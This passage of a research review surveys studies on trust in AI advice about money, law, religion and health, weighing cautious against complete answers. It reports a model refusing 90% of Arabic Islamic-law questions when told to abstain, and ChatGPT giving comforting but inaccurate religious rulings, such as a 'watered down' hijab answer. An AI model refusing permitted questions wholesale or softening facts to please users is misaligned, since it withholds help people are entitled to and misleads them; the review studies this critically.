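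A financial planner, like a lawyer, needs to know a client's circumstances. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) avoided the problem of missing facts by giving participants a full description of someone else's finances. Each of the 285 American participants read four situations, on subjects such as credit card debt, travel insurance and graduate study, with one piece of advice for each.

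The eight situations differed in how much was at stake, how far the outcome depended on unpredictable events, and whether an established financial principle gave a clear answer. The researchers also wrote each recommendation in the styles of a neutral AI assistant, a professional financial planner and an online forum member. Some participants saw a correct label for the source, some a false one and some none.

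The table shows how ratings changed, in standard deviations. The message rating combines how readable, well reasoned and relevant the advice seemed. The safety rating measures concern that the advice was misleading or could cause financial harm.

| Difference | Message rating | Concern about safety |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes instead of low | −0.24 | +0.44 |
| Clear principle instead of none | +0.10 (not significant) | −0.29 |
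| Planner's style instead of AI style | +0.33 | −0.25 |
| Forum style instead of AI style | +0.22 | −0.13 |

High stakes also lowered trust by 0.11 standard deviations and willingness to follow the advice by 0.16. This fits the idea that people are more careful when they have more to lose, even though the money in the experiment was imaginary. But the experiment compared four high-stakes situations with four others, each with its own advice, so some of the difference may come from the situations rather than the stakes.

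Greater concern about safety does not necessarily mean people want a more cautious answer. Every version made a recommendation, so nobody could choose one that held something back. Ratings of how well the advice acknowledged risk were only weakly linked to its overall quality, and were not significantly linked to trust once the analysis accounted for the other ratings. When participants later ranked all three styles for a new situation, 51% said acknowledging risks and uncertainties had influenced them, compared with 66% for clear reasoning and 60% for readability.

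The style of advice could matter almost as much as the stakes. Writing the same recommendation in a planner's style lowered people's concern about safety by more than half the amount that high stakes raised it. When people ranked the styles, 47% put the planner's first, 29% the forum style and 24% the AI style. The order was the same among people who saw no labels. An assistant can therefore make people feel safer about a risky decision by sounding professional, without giving them better advice.

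This only seems to conflict with the legal experiments, in which people preferred ChatGPT's advice. The human-written advice was produced differently in the two studies. In the financial study, Kapadia and colleagues wrote the planner's version themselves, starting from the AI's text and keeping its recommendation and main reasoning. Schneiders and colleagues used whatever three unpaid lawyers wrote, in a format that lawyers rarely use. Neither study shows that people generally prefer AI advice or professional advice. Only the financial study, which kept the recommendation the same, shows that people respond to how the advice is written.

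### Gaps that users forgive and errors they do not

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, observed 15 people using a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, five for each type of task. The researchers were testing software that compares a person's trust in a system with an estimate of how trustworthy the system is. Participants thought aloud, rated each response, and accepted or rejected it. A researcher sometimes secretly changed the model's instructions to introduce or correct a flaw.

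Participants said they could accept an incomplete answer to an open-ended task, but not errors in calculations, classifications or sources. One person on the legal task said that misusing precise terms "destroys trust" in professional work. Another wanted a risk analysis to be as complete as possible, but added, "I do not have the energy to read everything." This person would knowingly give up completeness, but to save effort rather than to make the answer more reliable.

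Participants' reactions did not quite match what they said they would not tolerate. The software's estimate of a participant's trust did not change after 16 of the 25 flaws. The estimate is crude, because it depends mainly on whether the person accepted the response and uses weights that the researchers did not validate. Not every flaw was an error of precision. Still, people can lose trust over an error only if they notice it. Estimated trust rose after five of nine corrections and fell after three, perhaps because some corrections revealed a mistake that the participant had missed.

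A single legal question can involve both kinds of task. A tenant who asks what to do about broken heating needs a list of options, which is open-ended, and a filing deadline, which is either right or wrong. If these 15 people are typical, the tenant would forgive a missing option more readily than a wrong deadline. But leaving out an option could do just as much harm if it was the tenant's best chance of getting the heating repaired. The tenant would probably discover the error after missing the deadline, but might never learn about the missing option.

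## Pastoral and religious advice

People disagree about what makes religious advice correct, so it is harder to say when an assistant deserves trust. American Christians are divided over whether AI should settle the meaning of a disputed Bible passage, while most pastors want it to set out the main readings and leave the choice to the reader. In one study, Muslim users were most satisfied with the answers to their most painful questions, but Islamic scholars criticised those answers most. Chaplains who tested chatbots on grief complained that they gave too much advice. These studies measured opinions, expectations, ratings and expert judgements, but none tested whether believers would choose a cautious answer over a fuller one.

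### What a believer needs from an answer

Some people ask an AI assistant what their religion requires of them. Others bring it grief, guilt or doubt that they might otherwise take to a priest, an imam or a chaplain. Help with such troubles is called pastoral care. *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (Wester, Cox and colleagues, 2026) describes it as emotional support in which the carer accompanies a person through suffering without trying to fix them. Chaplains in universities, hospitals and armies offer it to people of any faith or none.

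An answer about religious duties has to be faithful to the tradition the person follows. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Muslim who asks about saying a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Of the four main Sunni schools of law, the Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that this prayer is not prescribed, and the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that it is, so the right answer for a Sunni Muslim depends on which school they follow.

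This resembles the case of the tenant who has not said which country they live in, and the assistant can handle it the same way, by asking which school the person follows or describing all four positions. But while the tenant's address settles which law applies, a believer may be unsure which school to follow, or may be asking because they have begun to doubt the one they grew up with.

Atif and colleagues also distinguish a school's established rulings from a fatwa, a scholar's answer to one person's circumstances. This is similar to the difference between legal information and legal advice. A scholar giving a fatwa must know about the person as well as the law, and pastoral care requires still more. A correct ruling can hurt someone if it is given without kindness, but kindness alone doesn't make an answer accurate about the religion. Some needs can't be met without a human being, however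 good an AI's answer is.

### Trust in AI advice and worry about scripture

The polling firm Barna surveyed 1,514 US adults online in November 2025. *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (Barna, 2026) reports that 30% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is just as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Barna's summary rounds this up to one in three. Among practising Christians, 34% agreed and 60% disagreed. Agreement was higher among younger adults, at 39% for Generation Z and 44% for millennials.

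In the same survey, 74% of adults said they were concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture, as did 83% of practising Christians. Among the 442 Protestant pastors whom Barna surveyed in December, the figure was 94%. Since 34% of practising Christians consider AI as trustworthy as a pastor, at least half of that group must also worry that it will misinterpret scripture (34% + 83% − 100% = 17% of practising Christians).

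These views are compatible, because pastors misread scripture too. The statement about trust only compares pastors with AI, so someone who trusts neither can agree with it, as can someone who trusts both completely. According to Christianity Daily, the 30% also includes people who agreed only "somewhat". The figure therefore doesn't show that three in ten Americans would follow an AI's spiritual advice.

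Other answers suggest that many would at least consider it. Of practising Christians, 48% said they would completely or somewhat trust AI with growing spiritually, and 61% said the same of achieving financial stability. Only 12% of pastors said they would trust it with spiritual growth. But another Barna release in the series reports that asking about faith ranks near the bottom of practising Christians' uses of AI, so many who expressed this trust have probably never seen how AI answers a question about faith.

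Barna produced the research with Gloo, a listed company that sells technology and services to churches. The reports call Gloo a partner, but Quartr's *Gloo (GLOO) Registration Filing summary* (2025) lists Barna among Gloo's recent acquisitions and AI as part of its growth strategy. Gloo can benefit from both findings, since trust in AI suggests a market and worry about using AI to interpret scripture gives churches a reason to buy a specialised product. Religion Unplugged's *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology* reports that when the survey results on scripture came out, a Gloo executive told pastors to choose tools "aligned to God's word".

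This is no reason to doubt the percentages, and Barna publishes its sample sizes and dates. The headlines call for more caution. Gloo's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, a summary of the same survey, puts the 30% finding under the heading "AI Trustworthiness is Growing". It gives no earlier figure to show growth, and the survey measured people's trust in AI rather than whether AI is trustworthy.

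### Settling a disputed passage

Barna also asked what AI should do when interpretations of theology differ. The table combines the main figures from Barna's *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation*.

| What AI should do | Pastors | Practising Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Present all major interpretations without choosing | 60% | 26% |
| Say which interpretation is best | 10% | 26% |
| Not interpret at all | 9% | About 20% |

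The published figures show less clearly what most of the remaining respondents preferred, but Christians were about four times as likely as pastors to want only the most widely accepted interpretation.

On religious questions, the more cautious answer can be the longer one. An assistant that describes four readings of a passage gives more information than one that names the best reading, but it doesn't say which is best. Someone preparing a Bible class may find the list more complete, while someone who wants to know whether they may remarry after a divorce may feel that the assistant has not answered. In total, 69% of pastors and about 46% of practising Christians want AI to withhold judgement, either by listing interpretations neutrally or by offering none.

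Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, links the pastors' view to their practice of checking an interpretation against several commentaries before preaching on it. A list of readings suits someone with that training, but a churchgoer without it may have no way to choose among them and can then reasonably ask for the best one. Pastors may also prefer that their congregations bring such questions to them, although fewer pastors (63%) than practising Christians (72%) said they worried about AI replacing spiritual leaders.

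In a second question, respondents chose how AI should handle its own uncertainty about a contested passage. Every group's first choice was to see several interpretations side by side. Practising Christians' second choice was an explicit caveat, whereas 32% of pastors wanted AI to cite the scholars who disagree. Copeland argues that a citation sends people to the scholarship, while a caveat only tells them that a disagreement exists. The earlier experiments give this some support, since links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and general warnings mostly did not.

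These two questions come closest, of all the research on religious advice described here, to a choice between caution and completeness. Respondents picked between descriptions of what AI might do, but they saw no answers and gave up nothing by choosing. Religion Unplugged notes that the questions mentioned only "contested" scripture and named no passage. People might well accept a neutral list of ways to read the creation story but want a firm answer about their own marriage.

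### Answers that leave religion out

An assistant can also be cautious about religion by never mentioning it, which avoids misstating a doctrine or offending someone by assuming they believe. Such an answer does not look like a refusal, because it may be long and otherwise helpful. But a religious person who asks how to live with guilt may want to hear about confession or repentance, and to them an answer that leaves these out is incomplete.

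In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) call this pattern omissive bias. They work at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, four American universities with religious affiliations. They asked 27 language models the 150 questions in their AllFaith benchmark. The questions do not mention religion and include how to forgive someone and whether friends may lie to each other. One of the 27 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also checked every answer, including its own, for any reference to religious ideas, practices or leaders.

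They also surveyed 1,125 American adults. Each person imagined ten questions coming up between "two ordinary people" and rated whether they would expect each answer to refer to religion, from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The figures below come from Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*.

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
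| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics | 45% | 5% |

The gap on grief is 43 percentage points, but the way the researchers chose the questions made it larger. They first used language models to filter real chat logs, with instructions to keep only questions to which a strong answer would probably need to include religion. Later, they narrowed a set of 343 questions to the 150 on which people's expectations and models' answers differed most. The benchmark therefore shows that models leave religion out of many answers where people expect it, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

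Expecting religion to come up is also different from wanting it. By Wingate and colleagues' scoring, people expected a reference to religion 65% of the time in an answer to "How old is the universe?" The researchers present a model's reply of 13.8 billion years as an example of omission because it does not mention creation stories. But they did not ask respondents what they wanted from an AI, and many may have expected religion only because they know it often comes up in such conversations.

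A better example is a person who writes that they made a lot of mistakes in the past year and asks what to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 advised them to list the mistakes, apologise where possible and draw up rules for the next year. The researchers object that the answer didn't mention confession, absolution or forgiveness, which several religions developed for this situation. The objection is reasonable, since the person may want moral relief more than a plan. However, the answer ended by suggesting a therapist, counsellor, "spiritual advisor" or mentor. The paper scores it as containing no religion, although its rules give full marks for mentioning a religious leader. It is unclear whether a "spiritual advisor" counts as one, but the example raises some doubt about how the checking model scored passing references.

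Wingate and colleagues also report, in their results by theme, that models mentioned religion more often in answers about grief than in most other answers, and less often in answers about meaning and purpose. These results conflict with their conclusion that models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical troubles such as grief. The finding that models rarely mention religion is better supported than the conclusion about which questions lead them to mention it.

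### The case for a secular default

An assistant usually does not know what the user believes. Catholics, the largest religious group in the AllFaith survey, made up 21.9% of participants, and 18.3% described their religion as "nothing in particular", so advice to go to confession would suit only a minority. A grieving atheist may find a mention of prayer tactless, and someone who left a strict religious community may find it painful. Wingate and colleagues accept that companies may reasonably worry about seeming to proselytise.

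Work by the same research group gives another reason for reticence. The group tested how models respond to people considering a change of religion. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that the models encouraged moves towards some faiths and discouraged others. Nearly every model favoured Catholicism and was biased against Jehovah's Witnesses. If models talked about religion more often, they could pass on such biases more often.

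A believer who wants a religious answer can also ask for one in a few words, but a user who gets unwanted religious advice has already read it.

One reply is that secular answers have a slant too. Wingate and colleagues observed that models often suggest talking to a friend, teacher or coach but rarely to a priest or imam, and recommend meditation but not prayer. A user who regularly gets this advice may come to think that their religion offers little guidance on ordinary life. People also have to notice an omission before they can ask for what is missing, and the experiments on flawed AI reasoning suggest that they often don't notice.

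The disagreement narrows when an assistant has options between leaving religion out and preaching. Wingate and colleagues suggest that it could mention religious support as one possibility or ask whether the person would like a religious perspective. After a bereavement, for example, it could list clergy alongside friends and counsellors. This gives a secular reader a few more words to read but offers a religious reader a useful suggestion. The researchers did not test how either would react.

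### Comforting answers with mistakes in them

People who do ask a religious question face a different danger. In *Context-Dependent Alignment Failures in AI-Generated Religious Guidance*, Alam, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) studied 60 Muslim Americans who each asked ChatGPT a question about Islam and judged the reply. Four experts trained in Islamic scholarship then judged the same replies.

Afterwards, experts sorted the questions into three kinds. Neutral questions asked for information, such as what to do with a gift of forbidden food. Taboo questions covered subjects people might hesitate to raise with an imam, such as sex or drugs. Vulnerable questions revealed distress or had serious personal consequences. For example, one person with urinary incontinence asked whether God could still love them.

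| | Neutral | Taboo | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings that called the answer accurate | 92% | 71% | 53% |
| Expert ratings that called the answer complete | 84% | 57% | 40% |
| Answers that at least two experts wanted improved | 42% | 78% | 87% |
| Answers that the user wanted improved | 37% | 33% | 26% |

The experts thought the answers got worse as the questions became more personal, while users thought they got better. On neutral questions, users and experts objected to a similar share of answers, but often to different ones. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.19), and lower still on vulnerable questions (0.10). Each group contained only about 20 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 87% and 26% is too wide to be explained by the small number of questions.

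Some mistakes were omissions. One user asked whether one may pray after Fajr, the dawn prayer, and called the answer accurate and thorough, but it omitted that Islamic law forbids voluntary prayer while the sun is rising. Other answers led users to give up sound knowledge. One user had learned to wash seven times after contact with a dog's saliva. ChatGPT told them to wash once and repeat the ritual ablution before prayer, and the user concluded that their earlier belief "must have been wrong". The experts said the earlier belief was closer to the established rulings than ChatGPT's advice.

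In the clearest case of comfort hiding an error, a user unsure how to feel about the hijab asked ChatGPT whether she had to wear it. It stressed personal choice and said scholars disagree. The user found this "so comforting to hear", but the experts called it inaccurate because classical Islamic law treats the hijab as an obligation. One said the answer had been "watered down to be sensitive".

The experts judged the answer by classical jurisprudence, and a Muslim who gives that tradition less authority might rate it more favorably. But the user had asked what Islam requires, and she could not weigh the traditional position without hearing it. She liked an answer that was both less complete and less trustworthy. Like the Indian health workers who preferred the chatbot with a colleague's voice and accepted most of its errors, she did not know what she was giving up.

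The researchers next tested whether emotional wording itself makes answers worse. They took 212 taboo and vulnerable questions from Reddit and rewrote each as a neutral request for information. GPT-5 answered both versions, and an AI judge, whose ratings had agreed fairly well with the experts', compared the answers. For the 128 vulnerable questions, it rated the answer to the neutral version better in 90 cases and the answer to the original better in 24. But it still found that 68% of the answers to neutral versions needed improvement, compared with 81% for the originals. Two of the experts compared a smaller set without knowing which version was which and found only a slight difference.

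Emotional wording therefore explains at most part of the problem, and the model's weakness in Islamic law explains more. An answer can also be kind without leaving out doctrine. The expert who criticised the hijab answer wanted it to explain the obligation "with context and wisdom". A user might have found such an answer both comforting and accurate, but the study did not test one.

### Declining to give a ruling

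If models often get Islamic law wrong, they could decline to answer when unsure. The tradition respects this. Atif and colleagues quote a proverb among jurists that whoever says "I don't know" already has half of knowledge. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of legal reasoning across seven Islamic schools, also treats abstaining when unsure as responsible, not as a failure. Even the better models call for caution. According to *JaleesBench* (2026), the best one in that test answered 68% correctly and hallucinated in 21% of cases.

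Atif and colleagues measured how much is lost through such caution. They took rulings on worship, marriage and charity from an encyclopedia of Islamic law, had GPT-4o turn them into questions and answers, and corrected the results by hand. The final set had 120 questions in both Arabic and English, with a separate correct answer for each of the four Sunni schools. They tested six models, which newer ones have since surpassed. The best, GPT-4o, gave fully correct answers 46% of the time in English and 28% in Arabic. In English it did much better on the Hanafi school (56%) than on the Maliki (37%), possibly because more Hanafi material is available online. A model can therefore be more reliable for a Hanafi than for a Maliki who asks the same question.

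The researchers then told the models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and warned them that they would go to jail for a mistake. On the Arabic questions, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to answer 90% of them, answered 9% correctly and got 1% wrong. Without the instruction, it was fully correct on 26%, partly correct on 51% and wrong on 23%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how useful a partly correct answer is. For every 100 questions, the instruction would prevent about 22 wrong answers, but also about 68 that were at least partly correct. That would be a large loss for someone who only wants a general idea of a rule. Someone who needs to perform a ritual exactly might count partly correct answers as errors too, and would then avoid about 73 flawed answers while losing 17 fully correct ones. These figures are rough because the second test used only 48 Arabic questions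 and the scoring could mark an answer as partly correct merely for adding relevant information.

The same instruction had a very different effect in English. Gemini declined only 20% of the English questions and got about 40% wrong, while GPT-4o never declined and got about 45% wrong. When Gemini answered everything, it made more mistakes in Arabic than in English, but the difference was far too small to justify declining more than four times as often. A bilingual user could ask the same question in both languages and get a refusal in Arabic but a confident wrong answer in English.

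Atif and colleagues argue that abstaining is not enough in complicated areas such as finance, where a competent system should notice what the question leaves out and ask for it, as a scholar would. They also doubt whether AI should attempt *ijtihad* ("striving to the utmost") at all, the jurists' term for reasoning about entirely new questions. According to the tradition, God rewards a jurist who makes a sincere effort even if the conclusion is wrong. A model can produce a similar conclusion but cannot make a sincere effort in that sense, so greater accuracy would not remove the objection.

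### What chaplains would leave to people

Wester and colleagues interviewed 18 university chaplains from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, who raised a similar objection. In sessions of about an hour, each chaplain built four chatbots with a tool for customising ChatGPT. One was for students in general, and the other three were for invented students facing, respectively, a change of identity, a bereavement and a question of faith.

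Several chaplains thought the chatbots gave good advice, but that advice was not what students needed. One noticed that a short message about a mother's death got a 300-word reply. Another said the chatbot offered five points when it should have held back and listened. These answers were complete by the usual measure, but the chaplains would have preferred shorter ones. Saying less here would leave the student room to speak, rather than protect them from a false statement.

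The chaplains also felt that chatbots kept pressing for more information, whereas a chaplain lets the person decide what to tell and when. People with health problems, however, preferred Google's chatbot partly because it asked questions relevant to them. A question that helps identify an illness may feel like an interrogation to someone in mourning, so how useful it is to ask questions first depends on whether the person wants an answer.

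Some of these faults may be easy to fix. The chaplains spent only about five minutes on each chatbot, and a developer could make a chatbot give shorter replies and ask fewer questions. Other limits are inherent to chatbots. The chaplains said that a chatbot cannot share silence with someone, draw on its own suffering or take responsibility for the results of its advice. One thought that AI should help people without taking over human feelings, which it does not understand. Another pointed out that it does not guarantee secrecy.

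On this view, a chatbot may suggest questions to consider or first steps to take, but it should not present itself as a companion in grief. Referral also has a different purpose than in medicine, where a doctor can examine the patient and correct the assistant's mistakes. The student goes to a chaplain for company, even if the chaplain knows nothing that the assistant left out.

The study did not include students, who might value a chatbot because it is private and available at night. Chaplains also have a professional interest in believing that their work needs a human being. Still, one chaplain had seen that a chatbot can complement her work. Some of the young people who came to her for counselling had already talked to the AI on Snapchat, and it seemed to have helped them, but they made the appointment anyway.

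## Comparing the domains

British adults trust AI about as much on law as on health, and much less on personal relationships. American users care more about knowing when a chatbot is unsure on health, law or money than on everyday matters. Yet when researchers repeated the same experiment with different topics, people judged errors similarly. Comparing a study of patients with a study of tenants can't show how domains differ, because the participants, questions and answers also differ. A fair comparison needs the same people or the same design, and the main studies that do this don't cover religion.

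### Trust in AI by subject

*Large Language Models in the UK* reports a December 2025 online survey of 2,002 adults. Each person rated, for two of six subjects, how much they trusted information from AI chatbots and five other sources.

| Subject | Trust AI at least somewhat | Trust AI very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
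| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

About 670 people rated each subject, so the two-point gap between law and health could easily be due to chance, but the 29-point gap between health and relationships is too large for chance to explain.

The figure for relationships may be low because people doubt that anyone who doesn't know them can give good advice about their marriage, rather than because they distrust AI in particular. Even on that subject, people trusted chatbots more than newspapers, television or social media, and less than experts, online search, or friends and family. The order was almost the same for every other subject.

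This sample probably overstates the general public's trust in AI. Of its participants, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, and the odds of trusting AI were three to five times as high among people who used it at least weekly as among others. The differences in trust between domains are likely to be more reliable than the levels, but a trust rating doesn't show whether someone would prefer a more cautious answer.

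### When people want to know that a chatbot is unsure

The domains rank differently on how much people want to know when a chatbot is not confident in its answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly how important this would be. Health came first, with 79% calling it important, followed by law (77%) and finance (72%). Schoolwork, voting, careers and emotional support fell between finance and everyday matters such as recipes (59%), which were followed by relationships and family (58%) and role-play and games (42%).

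Relationships are near the bottom of this list, even though they are among the subjects on which people most distrust AI. This suggests that when people want warnings, they care less about distrust than about how much an error would harm them, or whether there is a correct answer to be unsure of. The conclusion is only tentative because the two surveys covered different countries. Respondents could also have called a warning important for all ten subjects without giving anything up.

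Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 5,151 American adults each saw one chatbot conversation about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions contained an error, such as a starting dose five times too high. Most versions included some signal of the chatbot's confidence or its sources.

Participants trusted the medical answer least, about a quarter of a standard deviation less than the gardening answer. People may be warier about medicine, but the medical answer was also the only one that always told the reader to consult a professional. Some of the lower trust may be a reaction to that referral. With one question per domain, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

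The confidence signals are a better test. Participants rated answers with a low-confidence signal 3.62 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.77 for answers with a high-confidence signal. This effect did not differ significantly between the three domains. Survey respondents had said that knowing about uncertainty mattered much more in medicine than in everyday matters, but participants in the experiment did not react detectably more strongly to it in medicine. They rated a single screenshot unrelated to their own health, which may have reduced any difference.

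At the end, the researchers told participants whether the answer was right. Trust fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right, and the average change did not differ significantly between domains. Wrong advice about watering a plant seems to have lowered trust in the chatbot about as much as advice to take a dangerous dose.

### Errors and AI checks in advising and medicine

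Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) at Colorado State University found a similar pattern when a human expert made the mistake. In their experiment, reported in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, 157 people played students who needed a course schedule. Their adviser either handled the request correctly or missed an invalid course choice. Some advisers worked alone, some asked an AI to check their work, and others had an AI that checked automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

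In a follow-up, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) adapted this design to medicine. They showed 166 people a video of an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician made either two errors or none, and again every error was corrected before the end. The AI made no mistakes in either experiment.

Errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, including trust, perceived expertise and willingness to use the expert again. None of these drops differed significantly between advising and medicine, so there was no clear evidence that higher stakes made people judge errors more harshly. With fewer than 30 people in most groups, the experiments could have missed a moderate difference. In both settings, the expert's errors had no significant effect on trust in the AI that caught them.

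In medicine, how the technician's work was checked significantly affected five of the eight ratings, and automatic AI checks scored highest on all five. The effect differed significantly between medicine and advising only for perceived expertise, which the table shows on a seven-point scale.

| How the expert's work was checked | Advising | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.87 | 4.61 |
| By an AI, when the expert asked | 5.67 | 4.99 |
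| By an AI, automatically | 5.73 | 5.71 |

In medicine, people considered the technician more expert with automatic checks than with either alternative, while in advising the three figures did not differ significantly. Kim and colleagues warn that their results don't show that stakes caused this difference, so we can't conclude from them that patients want a safeguard when more is at stake.

Another possible explanation is the study design. The adviser without AI worked unaided, whereas the technician without AI stopped twice to look at a reference book. Patients may have taken that as a sign of inexperience, and a few participants said the technician who asked the AI for help seemed inexperienced. In that case, automatic checks would have kept the technician's score from falling rather than raised it. This fits the results, since the technician with automatic checks scored no higher than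 the advisers.

Both experiments measured how people rated imaginary services, and the checks had no downside for the user. The experiments show how people judge a safeguard added to a complete result, but not whether they would accept less help to get it.

### What people would pay as tasks grow more sensitive

Sensitivity mattered in a choice experiment about privacy. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) gave 1,999 American AI users six choices, each between two hypothetical subscription plans. The plans differed in price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Each choice concerned a task for which the person already used AI.

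| Feature of the plan | Value per month, non-sensitive tasks | Value per month, highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No training on conversations | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The value of avoiding sponsored answers, $6.46 on average, stayed about the same. Each dollar value is the weight of a feature divided by the weight of price, so if people had merely cared less about price when a task was sensitive, this value should have risen along with the other two. They therefore probably did care more about privacy itself.

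Privacy is one element of trustworthiness because it is in the user's interest. It doesn't make an answer more accurate, and a private assistant can answer as fully as any other. Zou's respondents gave up money for privacy, so the experiment can't show whether they would give up completeness for a lower risk of error.

A cautious assistant may ask questions before it answers, which requires the user to disclose more. If people value privacy most on sensitive tasks, they may find these questions most intrusive on the tasks where answering them would help most.

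The dollar values are stated preferences, and respondents' past behaviour is a reason to discount them. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou also grouped tasks into categories such as information, coding and personal advice, so the results can't be used to rank health against law or finance.

*How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?* (Benedetti and Blasco, 2026), an experiment registered in May 2026, comes closer to measuring how much people value accuracy in each domain. According to its registry entry, 2,310 students in six European countries choose between chatbot plans that differ in accuracy, privacy, price, usage limits, image features and task domain. The registry lists no results or papers. The planned outcomes include a weight for accuracy and a weight for task domain, but not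 explicitly whether accuracy is worth more in one domain than in another. That comparison would require estimating the value of accuracy separately for each domain.

### Four possible causes

Health, law, finance and faith differ in how much harm an error can do, whether the user can check the answer, how easily they can reach a professional, and whether a correct answer exists. Comparing the four domains can't show how much each factor affects people's willingness to accept a less complete answer for a more trustworthy one. Even if the effects added up, there would be five unknowns, one for each factor and one for the baseline, and only four averages to estimate them from. To separate the factors, researchers have to vary them within a domain or hold one constant across several domains.

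Ploug et al. tried to hold the stakes constant by using three decisions that focus groups had considered about equally important: a home loan, guilt in an assault case and a diagnosis of skin cancer. They asked roughly 300 Danish adults per domain which of three AI systems they would trust most, and each person made six such choices. Having a professional take responsibility for the final decision mattered most in the loan and assault cases, while precision mattered most in the cancer case.

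Stakes are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may want someone to be accountable for a decision when it is hard to check whether it was right. A biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was right, but someone refused a loan may never learn whether they would have repaid it. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it concerned decisions institutions make about people, not advice people seek for themselves.

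Within finance, Kapadia and colleagues varied the stakes separately from two other properties. High stakes raised concern about safety far more than they lowered trust. Decisions that depended more on unpredictable events did not raise concern about safety. These properties, together with the style of the advice, its source label and the participant's familiarity with the situation, explained only 10% to 15% of the variation in ratings of quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice, so people facing the same situation still differed a great deal.

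People were less concerned about safety when an established financial principle gave a clear answer than when the decision depended on the person's preferences. The researchers call this third property verifiability, and it combines two of the four causes, whether a correct answer exists and whether the user can check it. A principle the user doesn't know may still settle the question, and the user then can't check the answer.

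A checkable answer offers little protection to someone who doesn't know how to check it or doesn't bother, as Warren's physics question shows. Anyone who remembers that acceleration is force divided by mass can see that a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons doesn't accelerate at 8 metres per second squared. Yet among participants who saw a confidence signal, the difference in accuracy ratings between right and wrong answers was not significantly larger for physics than for the drug dose.

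None of these studies varied how easily people could reach a professional. The British survey found that people trust experts more than chatbots on every subject, but according to its report, they may still choose a source they trust less because it is easier to reach. A pharmacist may be free and nearby, while a lawyer may cost more than the dispute is worth. Researchers could measure the effect of access by offering the same answer with a referral that takes either an hour or three weeks. If people accepted the faster referral but rejected the slower one, the wait would explain their impatience with caution better than the domain would.

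The effect of caution also depends on whether a question has a correct answer. Leaving out a doubtful drug dose makes an answer more reliable, but leaving out an opinion on whether to forgive a brother does not, because there was no fact to get wrong. Many religious questions fall between these cases. The right answer about a funeral prayer depends on the school of law a Muslim follows, so an assistant can describe each school's answer accurately without being able to say which school is right. A similar lack of correct answers may explain low trust in AI advice on relationships, but the British survey did not collect people's reasons.

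The table lists the comparable evidence. Its last two rows add the closest single-domain findings on caution and show whether anyone has tested a real choice.

| Finding | Health | Law | Finance | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British adults who trust AI information at least somewhat | 67% | 69% | Gap | Gap |
| American users who think it important to know when a chatbot is unsure | 79% | 77% | 72% | Gap |
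| Most important feature of a decision-making AI for Danish adults | Precision | Professional responsibility | Professional responsibility | Gap |
| Penalty for an expert's error, compared with academic advising | No significant difference | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Closest single-domain finding on caution | Patients gave up some practicality only for a large gain in accuracy | Lawyers preferred information to recommendations; gap for users | Withholding some advice made confident people accept more of the rest | 60% of pastors and 26% of practising Christians wanted all major interpretations and no verdict |
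| Knowing choice between a cautious and a complete answer, with real consequences | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |

Health and law look almost the same in the two surveys. The evidence that people want different things from AI in these domains comes mainly from the Danish experiment, in which the legal question was whether to convict someone of assault. An everyday legal question, such as a tenant asking about broken heating, may have more in common with a patient asking about a rash than with a decision about a criminal conviction.

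## Setting a default for each kind of advice

A developer can set a default by weighing the chance that an answer is right against the harm a wrong one would do and the help the person could get elsewhere. AI companies' written rules put no numbers on these factors, and recent state laws mainly prohibit chatbots from posing as professionals. In a test of Christian pastoral advice, general instructions made models better at referring people to human help, although only AI judges scored the results. None of this evidence shows what users would choose, because the companies describe how they want their models to behave and the studies score answers.

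### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer is worth b to the person who asked, a wrong one does harm c, and silence is worth nothing. If an assistant has a probability p of being right, its answer is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. Answering therefore beats silence when:

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good (b = 1, c = 4), the assistant should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

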